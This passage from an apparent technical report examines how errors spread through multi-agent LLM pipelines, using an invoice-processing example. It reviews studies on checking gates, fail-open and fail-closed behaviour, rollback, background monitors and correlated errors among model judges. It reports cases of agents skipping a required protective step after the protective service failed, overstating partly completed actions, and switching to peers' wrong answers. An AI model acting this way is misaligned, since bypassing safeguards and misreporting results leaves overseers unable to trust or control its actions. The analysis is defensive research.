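| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim preserved | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Claim transformed | 1.6% |

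Correction was much more common than amplification, but a weakened claim can do as much damage as the original. For example, the risk agent might give the same low score to a summary that says the price "appears to match" and one that says it matches, even though the first is less wrong. We also can't calculate a harm rate from these shares, because the table has no row for true claims that stayed true.

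Deletion helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains even though the hallucination score also fell. That score is an average over the claims in a response, so an agent can improve it by removing doubtful statements without correcting any, and may remove some true ones too. Jamshidi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. For an escalation rule, a lost fact can be worse than a false one, because someone may check a false claim in the analyst's summary that the supplier has new bank details, but nobody will check if a later agent has cut a true warning about them.

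The headline improvement also mixes the effect of an agent's position with differences between the models. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over the whole study equals the average for agents in first position, and LLaMA's equals the average for agents in third position. The main experiment therefore seems to have used the models in a fixed order, with the best-scoring model last. The size of the improvement at each stage is consistent with this. The researchers model the score at each stage as a fixed multiple of the previous score plus a constant, which has the same form as the repair formula. If that multiple is between 0 and 1, each improvement should be smaller than the one before. The published averages instead imply a larger improvement at the third agent (a drop of 0.079) than at the second (a drop of 0.071).

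A further experiment varied the order of the agents, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it came last. Seeing the other agents' work seems to have helped, lowering its average by about 0.086, somewhat more than half of the 0.150 drop in the main experiment.

A single agent that first retrieved relevant documents was more factually accurate than the chain, scoring 0.815 in one table and 0.798 in another. Its hallucination score was worse, at 0.352 or 0.333. The invoice company's important facts are in a contract, so this is another reason to let a later agent read the contract instead of asking several agents to improve a summary.

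### What an amplification factor of 17.2 measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT researchers, reports much larger numbers, with error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under central coordination. The factor of 17.2 cannot mean that a group of independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent in this study.

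The researchers compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent arrangement, several agents work in parallel and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. Under central coordination, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results before combining them. The independent agents do not form a pipeline, since none receives another's output. One agent's error can reach the final answer unchecked, but no other agent can build on it.

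Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that applies ideas from gene networks to agents, derives a limit on how much such a group can amplify failure. Suppose n agents each fail with probability p, and the combined result fails if any of their errors survives. If the agents err independently, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If each of n agents fails with probability p, the group fails with probability at most np, or n times as often as one agent, even if the errors overlap. Three agents that each fail independently 10% of the time fail as a group 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times as often as one agent. This is the same arithmetic as the 73% estimate, applied to agents in parallel. If a reviewer removes a share d of the errors, the upper limit falls from n to n(1 − d) times the failure rate of one agent. A reviewer that catches half of them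 reduces the factor of 2.71 to about 1.43. Banu assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct result, so its harm rate is zero.

A factor of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 agents, but the groups behind the factor had no more than four. This limit assumes that an agent in a group is as reliable as one working alone, but Kim and colleagues gave each member of a group a smaller budget. A simpler limit doesn't need that assumption. Their single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and so failed on 53.4%. A group that failed every time would fail only 1 / 0.534 = 1.87 times as often.

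The paper in fact has two measures. The task-level factor is the ordinary ratio of failure rates:

task-level factor = failure rate of the group / failure rate of a single agent

Kim and colleagues put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 is a trace-level factor, which they describe as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures and estimate from the tokens in each run's logs. Banu treats the 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates and finds it consistent with the theorem, but the current definitions in Kim and colleagues' paper rule out that reading.

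The average success rates show how far apart the two measures are. The last column is calculated from those averages, and its values are slightly below the range the paper reports.

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised (agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
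| Hybrid (orchestrator and debate) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Central coordination | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The trace-level factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret. The independent groups took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so they cannot have done 17 times as much work in total. The same paper also reports no coordination failures among independent agents, because those agents did not coordinate. The factor is best treated as an index for ranking the arrangements, not as a multiplier for error rates.

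The trace-level factor also does little to help predict success. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how performance varies with each of several variables when the others stay the same. The coefficient for the trace-level factor was 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.074), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This does not prove that error propagation is harmless, because the study gave each arrangement a single value of the factor for all tasks, and the regression therefore can't easily separate the factor's effect from those of other differences between arrangements. A related term suggested that a high factor goes with worse results on tasks where a single agent already does well (−0.080, p = 0.022), but that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing 19 coefficients at once.

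A single value per arrangement also hides large differences between tasks. Financial analysis questions divided naturally into separate lines of research, and central coordination raised the success rate on them from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1%. The failure rate therefore fell to 0.57 times the single agent's. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%, and the failure rate rose to 1.66 times the single agent's. In the game, the orchestrator gave agents subtasks that a single agent had no need to perform, such as checking an inventory that every agent could see.

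The study's classification of errors is more useful to the invoice company. Under central coordination, agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Numerical drift (rounding or unit-conversion mistakes that build up to a deviation of more than 5%) fell less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% to 18.3%, and in the hybrid arrangement it rose to 26.4%. An orchestrator that reliably notices a missing document may therefore still miss a wrong number.

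### Where repair is likely

Whether a later agent can repair an error depends partly on how easy the answer is to check. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that software engineering suits agents unusually well because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to do the checking. Long-term planning has no known right answer to compare a plan with, and early errors compound over every later step.

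Processing an invoice involves all three kinds of checking. An ordinary program can confirm that 40 units at €105 come to €4,200. An agent with the contract can look up the price, but it often may not, judging by the recent runs in which no agent opened a source to check a colleague's claim. It may take a lawyer to decide whether a late-delivery clause entitles the company to a discount, and if the analyst gets that wrong, the repair rate among the other agents could be close to zero. A single r for the whole pipeline would average these three repair rates.

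The company could estimate r and h for its own agents by having people establish the right answer for a sample of invoices. One day's invoices would not be enough. With 100 wrong summaries and 900 right ones, an observed repair rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and a harm rate of 5% has a margin of about 1.4 points. Within those margins, the error rate could settle anywhere from 8% to 23%, so the managers could not tell whether a second agent improves on an analyst who is wrong 10% of the time. After nine days the range would narrow to between 12% and 17%, which is enough to show that the second agent makes things worse, but people would have to check 9,000 invoices by hand. Planting known errors in the summaries would take less work, provided they are as hard to spot as the analyst's real ones.

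## Containment: checks between stages, stopping and undoing

An extra agent that rewrites its input can spoil more summaries than it repairs, so the invoice company may prefer controls that don't rely on an agent noticing a mistake. The company can test a message before the next agent reads it, hold a payment until a check has finished, or try to limit the harm afterwards. Each control misses some failures, and the company also has to decide what happens when a check itself fails.

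### Gates

A gate between the analyst and the risk agent could look up the contract price in the purchasing department's list, find €10.50 instead of €105, and return the summary with the difference marked. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a gate that checks each claim in a message this way. It holds the message, returns the rejected claims with the evidence against them, and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claims it still rejects and labels the doubtful ones as high-risk. Gates can also save money by running simple tests in ordinary code first. The system in *VReAct* (2026) uses a model to judge only where those tests are inconclusive.

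A gate cannot catch an error if it has no data to check it against. It can also miss an omission, because nothing in the message looks wrong. If the contract grants a discount for late delivery and the analyst never mentions it, the price check still passes. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) therefore adds a second test that compares the message with a list of what the next stage needs. A gate also cannot catch mistakes that the next agent makes after the check. In the mathematical model of *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), some errors remain even with perfect checking, because later stages introduce new ones.

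### The Hallucination Snowball study

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested where in a pipeline gates should go. Their pipeline writes financial reports with four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text from the agent before it. The questions came from FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about real filings with known answers. Of these, 140 had numbers that Singh and Pawar could alter.

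A program planted 346 errors, two or three per question, immediately after the researcher agent's stage. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with an example in which an error changes the figure for Boeing's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a cost increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the well-argued report.

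They first measured how easily two detectors could find the errors at each stage. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures, and the other was a program that compared numbers with reference data.

| Errors found in the output of | GPT-4o | Program with reference data | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
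| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. At the end, 82 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. On the researcher's output, other models scored both above and below GPT-4o, from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All of them missed wrong dollar amounts more often than wrong percentages, since a wrong cost figure can be plausible for a large company.

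The last experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, now with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. One had no checks, another had a numerical check after the last agent, and the third had the same check at each of the three handoffs. The third version also flagged the wrong figures for the next agent and instructed it to use the corrected ones.

| Result | No checks | Final check | Gates at each handoff |
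|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survive | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a pipeline has one. They advise companies to pay for the first check before any other, because by the last handoff nearly 90% of errors can no longer be caught.

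### How far the results support checking early

The final check ran after the report was finished, and it could detect errors but not correct them. The versions with no checks and with a final check therefore produced their reports in the same way, so the difference of 2.3 points (eight errors) between them can only be variation between runs. The experiment does not show that late checks are weak, because it did not test a final check that could block the report or return it, as a company would normally allow.

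The same reasoning weakens the evidence that the gates reduced quality. Since the final check changed nothing, the gap between 4.16 and 4.44 must also be variation, and it is larger than the 0.23 by which the gated reports fall below the unchecked ones. The rating also covered only internal consistency and was made without the right figures, so a report could not score higher for being accurate. Singh and Pawar did find a real defect in the gated reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the right one. They suggest giving that agent the correct value directly.

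A harder problem is getting reference data to check against. The program in the detection experiment compared figures with FinanceBench's answers, the supporting extracts and the researcher agent's own text from before the errors were inserted. The gates used the same kind of program with a looser tolerance. That is close to having the answer key, and a deployed pipeline may have nothing like it. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of how agent systems recover from faults, a model that routed work between agents recovered from 83% of hidden errors, but it had received the trusted value from the earlier stage, and the paper attributes most of the success to that value. The invoice company can check prices against its price list, but it has no similar reference for whether a late-delivery clause applies.

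Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive, which multiplies the miss rates of the three gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This assumes the gates miss errors independently. If they did, together they would catch 89.4% of errors, but they caught 76.9%. The first gate missed 85 errors. The later gates would have caught about 48 of these if they were independent, but they caught five. All the gates compare numbers in the same way, so a number format that makes one gate miss an error will often make the next one miss it too.

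The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors will pass every gate, but 23.1% did (80 errors). The paper instead compares the prediction with the 16.2% (56 errors) that survived to the final report, and attributes the gap to number formats and rounding. At least 24 errors therefore disappeared without any gate catching them, perhaps because the writer left the figure out.

Errors that disappear also distort the miss rates themselves. Singh and Pawar divide each gate's catches by all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. They also report how many planted errors remained after each stage, which allows a fairer estimate:

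| Gate | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

These counts come from rounded percentages, and a gate may sometimes catch an error that the other measure does not detect. Still, the second gate appears to have worked almost as well as the first, and the third much better than its 10.7% suggests. The second gate may also account for much of the reduction in errors. After the first gate caught 261 errors, 243 were still in the analyst's text, and the number fell to 85 only after the second. No version of the pipeline had the first gate alone, so we cannot conclude from the study that it contributes more than the other two combined. GPT-4o's decline from 72.0% to 50.9% is similarly ambiguous, because some of the errors it failed to find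 late in the pipeline may no longer have been there.

The comparison between gates and no checks is sound, and it supports a narrower version of the advice. A program can check a bare figure against a source more easily than a figure buried in a paragraph, and the next agent can still use the correction. Early gates also help because many errors start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in the larger of their two collections the median fault entered 18% of the way through. But 34 of the 95 runs had a second, independent fault. Singh and Pawar planted every error before the first gate, the arrangement most favourable to that gate. The invoice company should look up the price as soon as the analyst reports it, and check again just before the payment, with a gate that can hold the money.

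### Circuit breakers and previews

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts a stage after repeated faults. The company might stop all payments if the price gate rejects five invoices within ten minutes. This would contain a systematic fault, such as a software update that drops the decimal point from every price. It would not stop a single fraudulent invoice or an undetected fault, because a breaker only counts faults that other checks find. A breaker also stops sound work. In a simulation of 17 agents in *Recursive Governance* (2026), the system blocked six agents because they depended, directly or indirectly, on one that had failed.

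A preview shows what an action would do before anyone commits to it. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe business software whose tools find the record an agent means, show the proposed change and assess its risk. If the risk requires approval, the system saves the exact parameters and waits. After acting, the tool reads the record again and compares it with the request. Tools with irreversible effects always require a preview.

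Some previews also predict consequences. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a simulated chemical plant. Before accepting a proposal, the system copies the plant's state, runs the copy 30 minutes forward and tests the result against nine safety limits.

A preview is good at exposing an unintended effect, such as a payment to the wrong account, but it rarely helps when the agent is acting on a wrong premise. With the misread contract, the preview shows €4,200 going to the right supplier, as the agent intended. Conditions can also change between the preview and the action. The plant model treats the incoming material as unchanged since the copy was made, so it would not reflect a change ten minutes later.

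The final step, reading the record again, catches a different failure, in which the agent misreports what its action did. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the actual state after an action reduced wrong claims about its outcome by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The largest reduction, 52 points, came where an action had only partly succeeded and the agent overstated it. If the bank accepts three of five payments, this check can stop the agent from reporting that it paid all five.

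### When a check times out

Suppose the risk agent fails to answer in time on 2% of invoices, or 20 a day. Software that pays them anyway "fails open", and software that holds them "fails closed". If the timeouts fall at random, the 20 include 0.2 bad invoices on average. The risk agent would have flagged 80% of those, so failing open adds 0.16 bad payments a day, or about one every six days. Failing closed and sending the 20 to the clerk raises the clerk's daily load from 58 cases to about 77. On these figures, a busy company might reasonably choose to fail open.

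But timeouts may not be random. Long and badly scanned invoices take longest to check, and a fraudster can attach 900 pages to force a timeout. If five of the day's ten bad invoices time out, failing open pays all five, plus one more that the risk agent misses. Failing closed pays only that one, apart from any the clerk wrongly approves. In a complete outage, failing open pays all ten bad invoices, while failing closed holds up 1,000 invoices, which would take the clerk 17 days at the usual rate. The company would do better to hold them and run the check again when the service returns.

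Software can also fail open by accident, for instance by reading a missing risk score as zero. *PhenoIntel* (2026), a system for analysing images of plants, avoids this by storing every value with an explicit status, such as success, failed or not yet run. Checks in the code don't necessarily cover such cases. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. Most had checks before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement that the researchers derived for that call.

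An agent may proceed without a required protection even if no rule permits it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave seven models tasks that required a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and then made the protective service fail. In 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), the agent encountered the failure and continued without the protection. When the faults were random instead, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still finished the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so a manager who looked only at results would have seen nothing wrong. Better error messages did not reliably help. In a further experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs after receiving a verified report that the protection was missing.

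Results varied greatly between models, several of which were old. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. The outages explain only part of the problem, because about a third of runs lacked protection even when nothing had failed.

Ma and colleagues then put a block in the software that carried out the actions, where the agent could not bypass it. They observed no unprotected actions in 576 scheduled runs, compared with 97 in the runs without the block. However, when the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks under a plain block. It finished 21 of 33 when the system also told the agent what was missing and how to obtain it safely. The block also repeats its test just before each action, because a scan of yesterday's file does not cover today's file.

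In some systems, stopping is dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, rejects ordinary actions when its authorisation check fails but permits a small set of emergency ones, such as stopping movement or requesting human help. For radio networks, *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) proposes that the network continue with its last validated plan if the language model times out, and log the event for an operator. Payments have no equivalent of a last validated plan, because yesterday's approvals are no evidence that today's invoices are sound. Since a late payment usually costs less than an irrecoverable one, the company should hold an invoice by default when its check fails. It might make an exception for small, regular bills from known suppliers.

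### Undoing an action

An action is reversible if the company can fully restore the earlier state. A payment scheduled for Friday is reversible until the bank sends it. The delay only helps if someone finds the error before then, and waiting will not make the €4,200 payment look any more unusual.

After Friday, the company needs a compensating action, which offsets the first action without erasing it. It can ask the supplier to return the extra €3,780. An honest supplier will probably agree, but a fraudster will have emptied the account. No compensating action can undo the disclosure of a confidential contract to an outsider.

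A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's working state, to which the software can return after a fault. It prevents a crash from wasting the whole run, but restoring it usually doesn't reverse what the agent has done in the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can therefore repeat an action after being restored. In the test, an agent transferred money through a simulated bank and then crashed. The software restored the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent paid again. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent had generated a new number for the second request. The payment was duplicated in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't.

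The invoice company can avoid this failure by having ordinary code derive the reference from the invoice number, so that a second attempt carries the same reference. This also helps if the payment request times out, since the money may already have left.

Restoring a checkpoint also fails if the error came from the plan or the instructions, because the agent will follow them again. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a language model judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, and would have recurred. No human checked a sample of these judgements, so the numbers are rough. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents attempted some response in 34, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agent changed its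 next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

Newer designs are meant to restore an earlier state without losing information about why the attempt failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its environment together but keeps a record of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) divides recovery into three decisions: when to review the work, where to resume, and what knowledge to carry over.

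### Stopping an error that has spread

If the pipeline has saved €105 as the agreed price, correcting the analyst does nothing about the record, or about the later checks that have already used it. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, studied this situation in a smart home. A planning agent supplied a faulty device schedule, an assistant read it and began sending wrong commands to a lamp, and a separate agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. An alert about the schedule arrived 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The researchers compared several responses, with these averages over five runs:

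| Response to the alert | Further wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Pause everything that used the schedule | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Withdraw only the assistant's permission to use devices | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

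Rejecting the schedule worked perfectly when the alert came before the assistant had read it, but didn't work at all afterwards. The two most selective responses depend on Airlock's record of which agent has read what. Pausing everything that used the schedule did no better here than stopping the whole team, though it should have more of an advantage when the team also has unaffected work to do. Withdrawing one permission kept the assistant available, but most of what it told users was still wrong.

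The record works only if all messages and actions pass through the system. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats all of them as used, so it may also pause work that has nothing wrong with it. Stop commands also take time. At the busiest site, the slowest 1% of control commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer, and a payment can go out sooner than that.

### COCO: monitoring in the background

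Checkpoints and quarantines need a way to detect errors. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model as a monitor, which checks an agent's output while the rest of the pipeline continues. If the monitor detects an error with enough confidence, the system restores the agent's earlier state and original instructions. The agent then tries once more, with a diagnosis, some constraints and the failed answer added to its instructions. Later stages start again from the new answer.

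They tested COCO on difficult arithmetic, exam questions, programming and sentence writing, using small models from the Qwen and Llama families. The scores are averages over the four tasks:

| Working model | Monitor | Workflow alone | With COCO | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama | 0.699 | 0.744 | +6.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.699 | 0.742 | +6.2% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.581 | 0.636 | +9.5% |
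| Llama | Llama | 0.581 | 0.585 | +0.6% |

These gains are useful, but the reported comparisons don't include a plain second attempt, so they don't show how much the diagnosis contributes. Some of the improvement only recovers what the workflow had lost. On arithmetic, a single Qwen model scored 0.681, the workflow 0.640, and the workflow with COCO 0.699. In a test of COCO's parts on arithmetic and programming, asking the agent to reason step by step during the correction raised the average from 0.690 to 0.715. Adding the monitor's feedback procedure without step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.683, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the earlier wrong answer confusing the model.

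In one arrangement, tasks took an average of 15.0 seconds with background monitoring and 15.6 without it. With Qwen monitoring Qwen, the time rose to 22.7 seconds. Background monitoring saves time by letting later agents continue while the monitor works. That is harmless when the output is the answer to a sum, but the invoice company could pay before the monitor had finished. Its payment agent would have to wait for the monitor's result, which would lose some of the time saved.

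More recent experiments on checks during a run also report gains, with exceptions. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a background checker returns counterexamples to the agent and can reject a final answer up to three times. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the checker and 6 only without it. On research-level mathematics problems, it solved three only with the checker and none only without it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a case where a coding agent solved fewer tasks with a verifier than without one. The agent was told that the verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should offer varied ones, which disrupted its early work.

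COCO did worst when Llama monitored Llama, scoring below the unmonitored workflow on arithmetic and programming. Replacing the monitor with Qwen raised scores on three of the four tasks and slightly lowered the score on sentence writing. Qwen is also the stronger model, so the improvement may be due entirely to its strength and not to using a different model as the monitor.

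## Independence: when the reviewing agent shares the error

Qwen's advantage as a monitor may have come from its strength or from making different mistakes. The invoice company needs both qualities in its risk agent, because it relies on that agent to notice what the analyst missed.

Two checks are independent if knowing that one has missed a fault does not change the chance that the other misses it too. If each misses a share p of bad invoices, independent checks both miss p². The correlation ρ is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that miss exactly the same invoices. In general, the chance that both miss is

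p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single check's misses. For two checks that each miss 10% of bad invoices:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

In every row, the second check catches 90% of bad invoices when it works alone, so testing each agent separately would give the same result whether the second one was valuable or useless.

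A reviewing agent is independent of the agent it reviews if their errors are independent. Giving the two agents different roles, prompts or models does not guarantee this. For example, an agent called an analyst and another called a sceptical risk officer may still make the same mistake.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers know this problem from systems with backup parts. A second pump offers little protection if the same faulty relay design can stop both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 manual, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, defines a common-cause failure by four criteria: two or more components fail or degrade; they do so close enough together in time to threaten the system's task; the failures share a single cause and coupling mechanism; and the failures lie within the components' defined boundaries. The coupling mechanism is what exposes several components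 to the same cause, such as a common design or shared maintenance.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply the idea to software. In its basic form, the beta-factor method assigns a share β of each component's failures to shared causes. If p is 10% and β is 0.5, a shared cause makes both checks fail 5% of the time, and separate failures coincide in another 0.25%. The total is close to the 5.5% in the table, but β directs attention to the causes, which a designer can try to remove. Agents in a pipeline have several:

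| What the agents share | How both can approve the overcharge | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | It reads a blurred €10.50 as €105 each time | A different model or a person |
| Training data | Both learned the same mistaken rule about late-delivery discounts | An authoritative text of the rule |
| A retrieved document | Both look up a contract that a newer one has replaced | A check on the document's date and version |
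| An upstream summary | Both read "price matches contract" | The contract or another record of the price |

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues call the first kind of problem monoculture collapse. They give a hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, which miss the same new scheme and report high confidence because they agree. They add that models from different companies also tend to share design patterns, web text and training methods, so changing the supplier may not remove the common cause.

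### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

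Models that have little else in common can share more errors than random choice would predict because they pick the same tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated the agreement expected by chance from how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. They also measured how different two models' writing was by how poorly a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. A company could use such a measure to choose a reviewer, but even the most different pairs shared more errors on average than chance would produce.

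A rule that refers a case only when agents disagree fails when they all give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

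These studies measure whether models give the same wrong answer. The formula needs the correlation between models' errors, whether or not their wrong answers match. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which judged which of two responses was better in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs of models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8%, it predicts that both models in a pair will be wrong in 4.8% of cases, about 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent.

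The same team found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and small models with freely available weights. For checks with different error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The six commercial models in the study were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. Two models from different companies would therefore both be wrong in about 5.3% of cases. Using a small model as the reviewer, which is wrong 34% of the time, would lower this slightly to 4.8%. The two would also disagree in about 35% of cases instead of 11%, so a company that sent every disagreement to a clerk would need roughly three times as much of the clerk's time.

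Larger panels meet a limit. The effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent ones whose average would vary as much, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

for n judges with average correlation ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ = 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth 2.18. However many judges a panel had at that correlation, it could never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli used language questions on which people often disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

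Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of independent judges does not predict accuracy. Their three leading models were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right in 93.3% of cases. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.83 and was right in 91.5%. Correlations also depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The invoice company cannot assume that any of these values apply to its own contracts.

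### Changing the prompt or the model

Hossain and colleagues found no difference in error correlation between judges that shared a prompt style and judges that did not (0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.014). This suggests that a company can't make its agents' errors more independent just by giving them different instructions. However, both prompt styles asked for a comparison of responses, so the result may not apply to agents whose jobs differ more, such as an analyst and a risk agent.

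Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested prompts, context and models together. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and several models reviewed them. Starting a new conversation hardly changed which errors Claude found. Its review in the original conversation and its review in a new one had 59.9% of their combined findings in common, compared with 52–62% for two reviews under identical conditions. Reviews by Claude and by a different model shared 37–46%.

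Song then compared pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The mixed pair still tended to miss the same errors. Together they missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54. This difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.31.

Mixing models may have helped more because GPT-5.4 is strong than because it is a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, so the second Claude review added little partly because it was a poor one. Many of Claude's reviews were also in English, but the scoring program compared them with Korean descriptions and may have missed correct findings. Gemini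 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Claude reviewing itself.

### Agents that see each other's answers

Two agents with different weaknesses can still make the same error if one reads the other's answer first. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and distinguish it from monoculture because it arises from the interaction rather than the choice of models.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when labels placed them in another group. The models had no more evidence than before, so the fall does not show better checking. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved the 13.3% rate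 to 6.7%. Adding one peer with the right answer did not help when that peer belonged to the same group as the majority.

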